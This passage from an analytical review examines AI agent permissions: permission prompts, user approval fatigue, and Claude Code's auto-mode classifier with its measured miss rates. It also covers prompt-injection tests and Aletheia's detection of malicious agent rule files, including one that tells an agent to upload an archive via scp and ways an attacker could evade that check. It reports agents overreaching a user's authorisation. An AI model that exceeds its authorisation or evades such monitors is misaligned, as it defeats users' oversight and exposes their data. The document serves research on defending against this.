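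*When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) measured security flaws in the code of AI-generated browser extensions. It found that GPT-4o produced extensions with insecure requests to other websites in 5.0% of the test scenarios. One extension read login cookies and sent them to any requester without checking who it was. That extension would be a confused deputy even if it needed cookie access for its job, so the 5.0% rate is weak evidence of how many extensions request permissions they don't need.

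The closest research on Android examines the advice models give. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (2025) describes a study that compared answers from GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, with accepted answers on a programming forum. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) classifies the instructions given to agents in build workflows.

There appears to be no published figure for the share of AI-written mobile apps, browser extensions or build workflows that request more permissions than they need. There also seems to be none for AI-written cloud policies, although *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether models could write them correctly.

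For some cloud software, *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) uses the calls in each function's code to work out which permissions the function needs, then looks for any beyond those. The method has to allow for needs that don't appear in the code, such as permission to write logs, or it will count them as excess. Researchers could apply the same comparison to matched programs written by people and by models.

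### Excess permissions before AI

Without such a comparison, we shouldn't blame AI for every surplus permission in AI-written code. The earlier 99.8% figure, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, comes from a 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows by Koishybayev and colleagues. Most of those workflows predate coding agents. The share of over-privileged workflows is so high that most developers probably accepted whatever access the platform supplied.

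Given this baseline, AI could hardly do worse than people in a future study that only counted over-privileged workflows. Researchers would need to measure how much unnecessary access each workflow has, since being able to read one extra file is much less dangerous than being able to rewrite the whole repository.

### Why passing tests favours broad access

People and models may grant too much access for the same reason. A missing permission causes an error, often on the first run, but a program with surplus permissions still passes its tests, so nobody has an immediate reason to remove them. In terms of the sets defined earlier, the program passes whenever A contains all of N.

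Uncertainty strengthens the incentive to ask for extra permissions. Suppose a programmer or model is unsure about ten permissions, each with an independent 5% chance of being needed. Leaving out all ten gives the program a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of working. Including all ten guarantees that the program won't fail for lack of one of them, though on average 9.5 will be unnecessary. A programmer or model judged only on whether the program works therefore has a reason to include all ten.

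The same would apply to a model trained on completed tasks. In the enrolment example, the student ends up on the course whichever tool the agent uses, so a test of the result would give both choices full marks. Yang and colleagues instead designed training that gave a reward of 1 for finishing with ordinary tools and a penalty of 1 for using a powerful tool too early, with small adjustments for efficiency. None of these experiments shows how much of the excess access in existing models comes from training on tests.

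### Removing one permission at a time

Rerunning tests with less access can also reveal access that isn't needed. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to look for access that an attacker may have added to a repository's rules for coding agents, in files such as `AGENTS.md`.

In their main example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The repository's rules also tell the agent to upload `artifact.tar` to another computer before it finishes, using the copying tool `scp`. Aletheia then does the following:

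1. A language model translates the rules into three permissions, which are to read the archive, run `scp` and connect to the other computer.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows all three, along with the access that renaming the function requires.
3. Aletheia restores the original project, removes the permission to connect, and runs the task again. The agent still sees the instruction to upload the file, but the sandbox blocks the connection.
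4. The same tests check both versions of the code. If the renamed function works in both, the task didn't need the connection, and Aletheia marks the rules as suspicious.

Aletheia repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other two permissions, restoring the connection each time. A list of n permissions therefore takes n + 1 runs. Aletheia also checks that each removal reduces access. If the rules also included a request for the whole project folder, the agent could still read the archive after losing the archive's own permission, so a successful run would not show that the permission was unnecessary.

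Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. On average, checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22. But Shi and colleagues tested every file with the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same task, renaming a function. That task needs so little access that almost any additional request will look unnecessary, including one that a legitimate release process would need. The false-positive rate could be much higher if the harmless files requested more access. The published results don't show how many permissions those files requested, or whether a simpler check that flagged anything beyond basic project access would have done as well.

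A failed run does not prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have made a mistake. An attacker could exploit this by telling the agent to abandon the task if the upload fails. The restricted run would then fail its tests, and Aletheia would not flag the permission to connect.

The results also can't be combined into a minimum set of permissions. If two editing tools can each rename the function, the task still succeeds when either one is removed, but fails when both are. Such alternatives are common in some real services. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. It found no single smallest set for 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which is Microsoft's interface to email, files and other services. For Google, the share was 3.2%. The competing sets always allowed different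 operations, so after a search for the smallest set, like MiniScope's, someone must still decide which operations would be safer to allow.

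## Records of how deployed agents ask and how users answer

When rules don't determine what a program may do, the software usually asks the user. The earliest detailed records of how people answer come from phones.

### What Android users noticed

In 2011, anyone installing an Android app saw a screen listing its permissions and could accept all of them or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 observed participants who had installed apps by themselves before, 4 looked at the permissions and 10 did not know that the screen listed any.

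Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular Android permissions allowed. An answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. Some mistakes probably came from the labels. Android listed permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, nearly as many as the 30 who chose phone calls.

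The study also contains an early hint of permission fatigue. Of the ten observed participants who knew about the permissions but ignored them, three said they used to look at them but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suggest they had tired of the warnings, which about 90% of apps displayed. Three people's recollections cannot show how common such fatigue was.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, examined how often a phone would have to prompt its user to approve every sensitive request. They lent modified phones to 36 people for a week and logged each use of 12 permissions, such as reading location or text messages. The average phone made 11,598 such requests a day, of which 5,111 gave an app sensitive data. Prompting for only those 5,111 would mean 213 prompts an hour, or one every 17 seconds, which is more than anyone could answer.

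At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when apps made 423 of these requests. Participants would have refused 149 of them (35%), most often because the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing. They would have refused 29% of requests from apps on the screen and 43% from apps in the background. iPhones at the time prompted users only when an app first requested a type of data, so one approval covered both on-screen and background requests.

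The 35% figure reflects preferences people stated afterwards, when refusing had no consequences for them. In real use, refusing can break the app. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an earlier system that withheld data from apps and broke a third of the apps its developers tested.

The researchers also tried to predict which requests a person would refuse. Given one request the user would refuse and one they would allow, the model could tell which was which about 70% of the time when the phone's screen was on, compared with 50% for guessing. People differed so much that a useful system would have to learn each user's preferences. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) developed the idea of deciding clear cases automatically and asking only about the rest. Several coding agents now do this with a language model.

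### How often agents ask, and in what form

Coding agents make fewer requests than phone apps, but still too many for users to read carefully. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) applied different permission policies to the logs of 52 real coding sessions containing 28,087 tool calls. Asking about each action that could change something would have interrupted 53% of the calls, or about 290 per session. A list of approved commands would have reduced this to 29%, or about 150 per session. These figures were calculated from logs, and nobody in the study answered the prompts.

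Zhao's own system lets an agent work freely on a copy of the project and asks the user before merging the changes into the original. By his count, this would leave about six questions per session. But each question could cover a whole day's edits, so a careful answer would take much longer.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users influence what an agent may do. It classifies each system by how users state a policy, how the system derives rules from that policy, and how it enforces them.

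| Stage | Options, from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| Stating a policy | No input; ordinary language; labels such as "public" or "private"; a fixed menu; structured rules; a full program |
| Deriving rules | A model predicts them; a model translates the user's policy; ordinary code translates it; the system uses the policy exactly as written |
| Enforcing rules | The agent's voluntary compliance; checks by the tool's provider; a model's judgement; checking code that a model writes; ordinary checking code; the user's decision each time |

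AC4A, for example, lets users choose from a menu or describe a policy in ordinary language, which a model then translates.

Three aims recur in the 21 systems. Twelve demand little effort from users, eleven define their policies formally, and twelve enforce them deterministically, without relying on a model. Five combine low effort with deterministic enforcement and two combine low effort with formal policies, but none achieves all three. AC4A comes close, but it doesn't formally define its resource types, and applications could use a model in the functions it relies on. PAuth, which the review does not cover, arguably comes closer, though it still depends on a model to translate the request.

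Michael and Roesner also found that only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents did better on this point but worse on the other three. Between late May and early June 2026, the researchers tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI. They granted each product permissions where it offered any, such as access to a test Gmail account, and requested tasks under every available setting. Then they revoked the access and checked whether it had ended.

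The products mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automatic decisions that users could barely inspect. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a visible setting for automatic review, but it was off by default, and users could turn it on only for all the tools in a session at once.

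Claude's chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Users could avoid it only by blocking the tool altogether. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. They could not inspect any of the products' code, and the companies may have changed this behaviour since.

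### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic has published more figures on users' answers than other vendors. Early in 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts.

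Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that approved shell commands in advance. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with such a broad rule was either about 48% or about 24%.

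Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either tried this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is a poor measure of risk, because someone who stopped the prompts for one harmless command counts the same as someone who turned them all off.

These habits affect the 97% approval rate, which covers only requests that reached a person. It excludes requests that allow rules approved automatically and requests from sessions where users bypassed prompts. The users who still saw prompts may have been more careful than average, or may never have changed the settings.

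### Whether a high approval rate means fatigue

Anthropic treats the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, while acknowledging that most of the requests are probably safe. The approval rate alone cannot separate these explanations. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the chance that a user refuses a harmful request, and f the chance that they refuse a harmless one. Then:

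approval rate = 1 − hc − (1 − h)f

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, so h = 0.001. Four very different users would have these approval rates:

| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reads carefully and sometimes prefers another method | 100% | 2.9% | 97.0% |
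| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 97.0% |

If harmful requests are very rare, an attentive user would approve nearly everything, and nearly all refusals must be of harmless actions, perhaps because the agent chose an awkward method or the user wanted to give it new instructions. Two users who each approved 97% of requests could therefore differ completely in how much harm they prevented.

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have paid less attention, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the mix of users and the prompts they saw may have changed. Comparison with plans is also difficult, because people expect to discuss a plan and can reject it just to change its design.

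A lower approval rate can be a good sign. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. If 1,000 requests include one harmful request and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the harmful share rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. A user who judged every request correctly would approve a slightly smaller share, but would have 840 fewer requests to read.

To measure fatigue, researchers need to know the right answer to each request and compare people's early decisions with their later ones. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers used requests with known answers. Code review records contain long series of decisions by the same people, but without known answers.

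### Reviewers of agents' code

Coding agents often submit their work as pull requests, which people then review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into two halves, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Approval rates rose for just over half of the reviewers and fell for 28%.

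The comparison of halves is safer to rely on than the comparison of tenths. The researchers formed the tenths by pooling everyone's reviews and sorting them by whether each was the person's first, second and so on. They do not say clearly whether they adjusted for how many reviews each person wrote. If they did not, the last tenth would come mainly from the most active reviewers, who may have been more lenient from the start.

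Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, even though the pull requests did not get smaller. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to reduce their comments most. In the same projects, approval of code submitted by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust does, because a reviewer with justified trust would keep inspecting code as closely as before.

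Comments are a poor measure of inspection, which weakens this argument. Reviewers usually comment when they find a problem, so better code would bring more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. The agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure code quality. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicts approval better than the calendar date does, which suggests that better agents are not the whole explanation. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs an agent does well and assigned it those jobs.

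The median time between a pull request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. The study is good evidence that people approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience with it, but weaker evidence that they approve more mistakes.

### How automatic review works

Automatic review spares users most of these decisions by giving them to a second model. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

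1. The harness checks the action against a fixed list of safe tools, such as file search, and against the user's own allow rules. Matching actions run immediately. Auto mode ignores rules that would allow arbitrary code, including blanket approval for Python.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without further review, because the user can inspect and undo them later through version control.
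3. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a language model with written criteria. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning through it, and may allow it after all.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over. If no user is present, the run ends.

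The classifier's criteria include more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting data irreversibly, sending it to outsiders or turning off logging. They also include a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the particular action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

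The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. In the receipts job, for example, it does not receive the small print telling the agent to email the folder to a stranger. It receives only the user's request for a spreadsheet and the agent's command to email private files, which does not match the request. Leaving out the agent's explanations also keeps a mistaken agent from persuading the classifier to approve its actions.

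This protection has a drawback. If the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer, the agent has to look up the job's number. The classifier cannot determine whether that number came from a reliable list or a guess.

A separate check scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If any text resembles a prompt injection, the check adds a warning but still passes the text to the agent. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier reviews the assignment, because the second agent would otherwise treat it as the user's own request. The classifier reviews the second agent's actions again when that agent returns its work.

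On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had set a different default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. A project's settings file cannot turn on auto mode or the bypass mode, so downloading a malicious project does not silently remove permission prompts. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

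### How many harmful actions the classifier misses

Anthropic's early tests measured how often the classifier blocked a harmless action and how often it allowed a harmful one. The table shows both error rates for the quick answer alone and for the complete process.

| Test actions | Error | Quick answer only | Complete process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
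| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the unnecessary blocks, but it also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases came from actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

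At these rates, a count of blocked actions is a poor measure of safety. In 10,000 actions with one harmful action per thousand, the classifier would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40. Because it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 25 harmless actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5% chance of at least one mistaken block. Mistakes alone could therefore explain why about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block, a figure Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier was "doing real work".

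*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found a much higher miss rate. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for tasks in running and deploying software. Each request made the user's aim clear but left out something important, such as which resources the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation.

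Part of the gap between the 81% and Anthropic's 17% arises because AmPermBench concentrates on tasks with unclear authorisation, where Anthropic had found most of its misses. Step 2 explains another part, because many risky changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Version control can restore such a file, but it cannot undo what happens if another program acts on the edit first. Ji and colleagues published their results in April, so the 81% may not describe later versions.

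*Ajar* (2026), another independent evaluation, tested auto mode by instructing the agent to propose particular calls. Auto mode allowed some calls and blocked others when the instructions were in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, but it allowed every call when the same instructions were in the user's message. This fits a design that treats the user's words as authorisation, but it implies that someone who pastes a stranger's instructions into a request could accidentally authorise the resulting calls.

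Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, and Apollo withheld others for a second test. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on the attacks Anthropic had not seen.

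### The commissioned injection test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested models against prompt injection for Anthropic, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or leaked data.

| Agent and model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
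|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% for each of three models |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence of what auto mode adds, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Automatic review had many more attacks left to stop in Codex, where successful attacks fell from 137 to 42. The results are therefore clearer evidence that OpenAI's reviewer helps than that Anthropic's does, even though Claude Code was safer overall.

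Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models or reviewers in the test. It also used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out any protections in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved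 sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This is more relevant than an approval rate because it measures harm that actually occurred. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. If it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, for example, there would be about 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 7.2 in auto mode, which reverses the comparison. Auto mode has the lower overall rate only if the system flagged its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

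Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, which would make manual mode look worse than it is. Others may have chosen auto mode for long, unsupervised jobs with more opportunities for harm, which would bias the comparison the other way. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, since heavy users of agents may be more likely to adopt auto mode.

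Anthropic developed auto mode and chose which results to publish, so independent access to the records would help. The change of default on 14 August also allows a better comparison, between serious harm per session in the weeks before and in the weeks after. Many users changed modes that day without choosing to, so the result would depend less on who preferred which mode.

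## Controlled experiments on approving and refusing

When researchers plant the bad requests themselves, they can count how many of them people refuse.

### One dangerous command per person

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

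The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic adds that 800 commands got past the tester but not auto mode, and that 6 got past auto mode but not the tester. That is enough to work out the full table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

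If either the testers or auto mode's reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the testers would have stopped alone, but only 6 more than the reviewer would have, a gain of about half a percentage point. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They caught only 6, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, and a person is a weaker backup than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% implies.

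Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers or auto mode refused in this study. Auto mode probably did not score well by blocking indiscriminately, since it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier tests. The testers' result is harder to interpret. They could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones if they also refused 13% of harmless prompts, but if they refused none, 143 of them had noticed something wrong. They may also have been less careful than a developer at work, because none of their own code was at risk.

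### Whether attention fell during the session

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

The drop from 17% to 5% could reflect permission fatigue, but it could also arise because the two percentages come from different people, since each tester met only one dangerous command. Testers who read every prompt get through fewer in an hour than those who click "Allow" at once. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and block 25% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% are hasty and block 5%. Early in the session, the average is (0.6 × 25%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 17%. If only the hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the average at that point is 5%. Both averages match Anthropic's figures,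 even though no tester in this example became less attentive. Anthropic does not say how it decided when each tester would meet the command, or how many people were in each group.

Even a real decline within individuals might not be caused by fatigue, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. The code-review records that Yu and colleagues studied don't settle which explanation is right either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, but it describes its results as modelling, so they don't show whether people behave that way.

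A better test would give everyone 60 prompts and choose at random whether the dangerous one came fifth or fifty-fifth. It would also have to count the people who quit before the end, since they might be the careful ones.

### Rules that people write in advance

If repeated prompts are the problem, users could answer most of them beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Yan preregistered the study, recording the main analyses before collecting the data.

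Participants supervised a simulated assistant for one day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. It attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreaches, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had requested. The assistant tried, for instance, to buy a $25 lounge pass, delete an old work timesheet and read private messages. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but permission worked in one of three ways:

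- *Asking every time.* The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- *Model review.* A language model had decided in advance to allow 8 actions and send 10 to the participant.
- *Own rules.* Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

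| | Asking every time | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreaches | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreaches blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreaches they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with asking every time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with model review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the required actions in every condition, so people were not blocking overreaches by refusing everything.

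The 53.9% for model review measures people's judgement, because the model sent all 7 overreaches to the participant and blocked none itself. If the model had blocked everything it was unsure about, no overreach would have gone through, but the assistant would also have failed to book the airport ride, discard a promotional email and delete a duplicate itinerary, all of which the user wanted. Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions itself, so the two studies' figures for automatic review are not comparable.

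Yan first assigned people to conditions at random, then recruited more people only for the rules condition because it was short of participants. Among the 94 people from the random stage, the rules blocked 25.0 points fewer overreaches than asking every time, so the later recruits did not create the result. However, only 16 of those 94 had written rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other conditions, and equal odds of assignment would rarely produce such an uneven split. Either the odds were unequal, or more people abandoned the rules condition, which had an extra set-up step, and those who finished it may have been unusual.

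### Why fewer prompts did not bring better decisions

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so fewer than a fifth of the rules decided requests in advance. Of the 245 attempted overreaches in this condition, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

The people with rules approved 67% of the overreaches they saw, compared with 40% for the people the assistant asked every time. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference. The people with rules saw fewer prompts than the others, who answered all 18, and they spent about 9 seconds on each, compared with about 8. A larger share of the prompts they saw also deserved refusal.

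Part of that gap arose because participants weren't asked about every action. A "never" rule for private information automatically refused requests to read messages, so the remaining prompts went disproportionately to people inclined to say yes. But the overall blocking rate, which includes automatic refusals, was still 20 points lower.

The more likely problem is that choosing "ask" feels cautious to people but does not help them make the later decision. The prompt described the action but did not point out that the user had never requested it. Before the task, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve the matching overreach under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions an "ask" rule will leave for them to decide. Writing rules may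 also have made people feel that they had already made the important decisions, but this is a guess because the study did not collect reasons.

Participants were reluctant to commit partly because the categories were broad. "Never delete anything" would have protected the timesheet but also stopped the assistant from removing the duplicate itinerary. Breadth doesn't explain why 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, where both attempted actions were overreaches and "never" would not have blocked anything legitimate.

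Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who answered every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, presumably because they liked the idea. Excluding that action, they approved 32% of overreaches and the people with rules approved 61%, so that action does not explain the gap between the two groups.

A real product would also have to sort tools into the categories. Yan built a classifier for this and tested it on 120 tools, although the experiment used fixed labels. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

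### Approvals that hold only within bounds

Yan's participants had to choose a rule before seeing any request. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. When a request arrives, ConLeash offers a rule limited to actions like the one requested.

ConLeash describes each tool call by where its data comes from, where the data goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the call does (such as read, write or delete). An earlier approval covers a new call if and only if all four properties fall within what the user approved.

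Suppose an agent answering a customer needs to search a folder called `/project/sales/` for prices. ConLeash prompts the user to allow either this one search or all searches in that folder, and the user chooses the folder. Later searches there run without a prompt. If the agent then tries to edit a price list, ConLeash prompts again because the effect has changed from reading to writing. It also prompts if the agent tries to search the whole home folder or open a password file stored with the prices. An ordinary "Always Allow" for the search tool would have permitted the search of the home folder.

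Users can also write absolute limits, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", which override any approval. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so compressing a private file before emailing it does not evade the limit. A language model assigns the properties to each call and ordinary code compares them, so a mislabeled call can be wrongly allowed or cause a needless prompt.

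In records of 50 real coding sessions, Li and colleagues identified 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash flagged 278 of them and auto mode blocked 6. A call can exceed an earlier approval and still be what the user wants, for example when an agent moves to a second project folder to start the next job, so the 98% of calls that auto mode did not block were not necessarily harmful.

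Li and colleagues also tested ConLeash with 16 people, who each completed three tasks with it and three with ordinary prompts offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Four of the six tasks included actions that went too far, such as emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. Participants gave a lasting but limited approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with a lasting approval to a whole tool in 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash's stored approvals let 41.9% of tool calls run without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

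In three further tasks, participants wrote their own absolute limits, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The failures came from wording such as "don't touch my photos", which was too vague to turn into a rule.

Participants in the ConLeash study were evidently more willing to commit to a narrow rule for a request in front of them than Yan's participants were to commit to a broad one in advance, though the two studies differ in many other ways. The ConLeash study does not report how many excessive actions participants refused. ConLeash asks the user about those actions, as an "ask" rule does, and Yan's participants approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about. The preference figures also deserve some caution, since one of the system's developers moderated every session by video call.

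### What a prompt shows and when it appears

A permission prompt can be accurate and still omit what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine no matter what code the script contains. A prompt can also omit something the agent did earlier. Suppose a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a malicious note leads it to copy the full invoices into `report.csv`. The prompt to send `report.csv` to the auditor then names an approved recipient and an ordinary file, without showing that the file contains the invoices.

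Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on cases like this. They assigned 20 volunteers to each kind, and every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The fourth kind contained the same facts as the full log, but joined the relevant ones into a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It contained no statement about whether the action broke the user's instructions.

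| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. Stating their combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not preregister it.

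These detailed prompts would be much less worthwhile where harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment. For every 1,000 requests, replacing the short description with the best version would stop about 0.3 more harmful ones, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. A detailed prompt therefore makes most sense for the few actions that another check has already flagged as suspicious.

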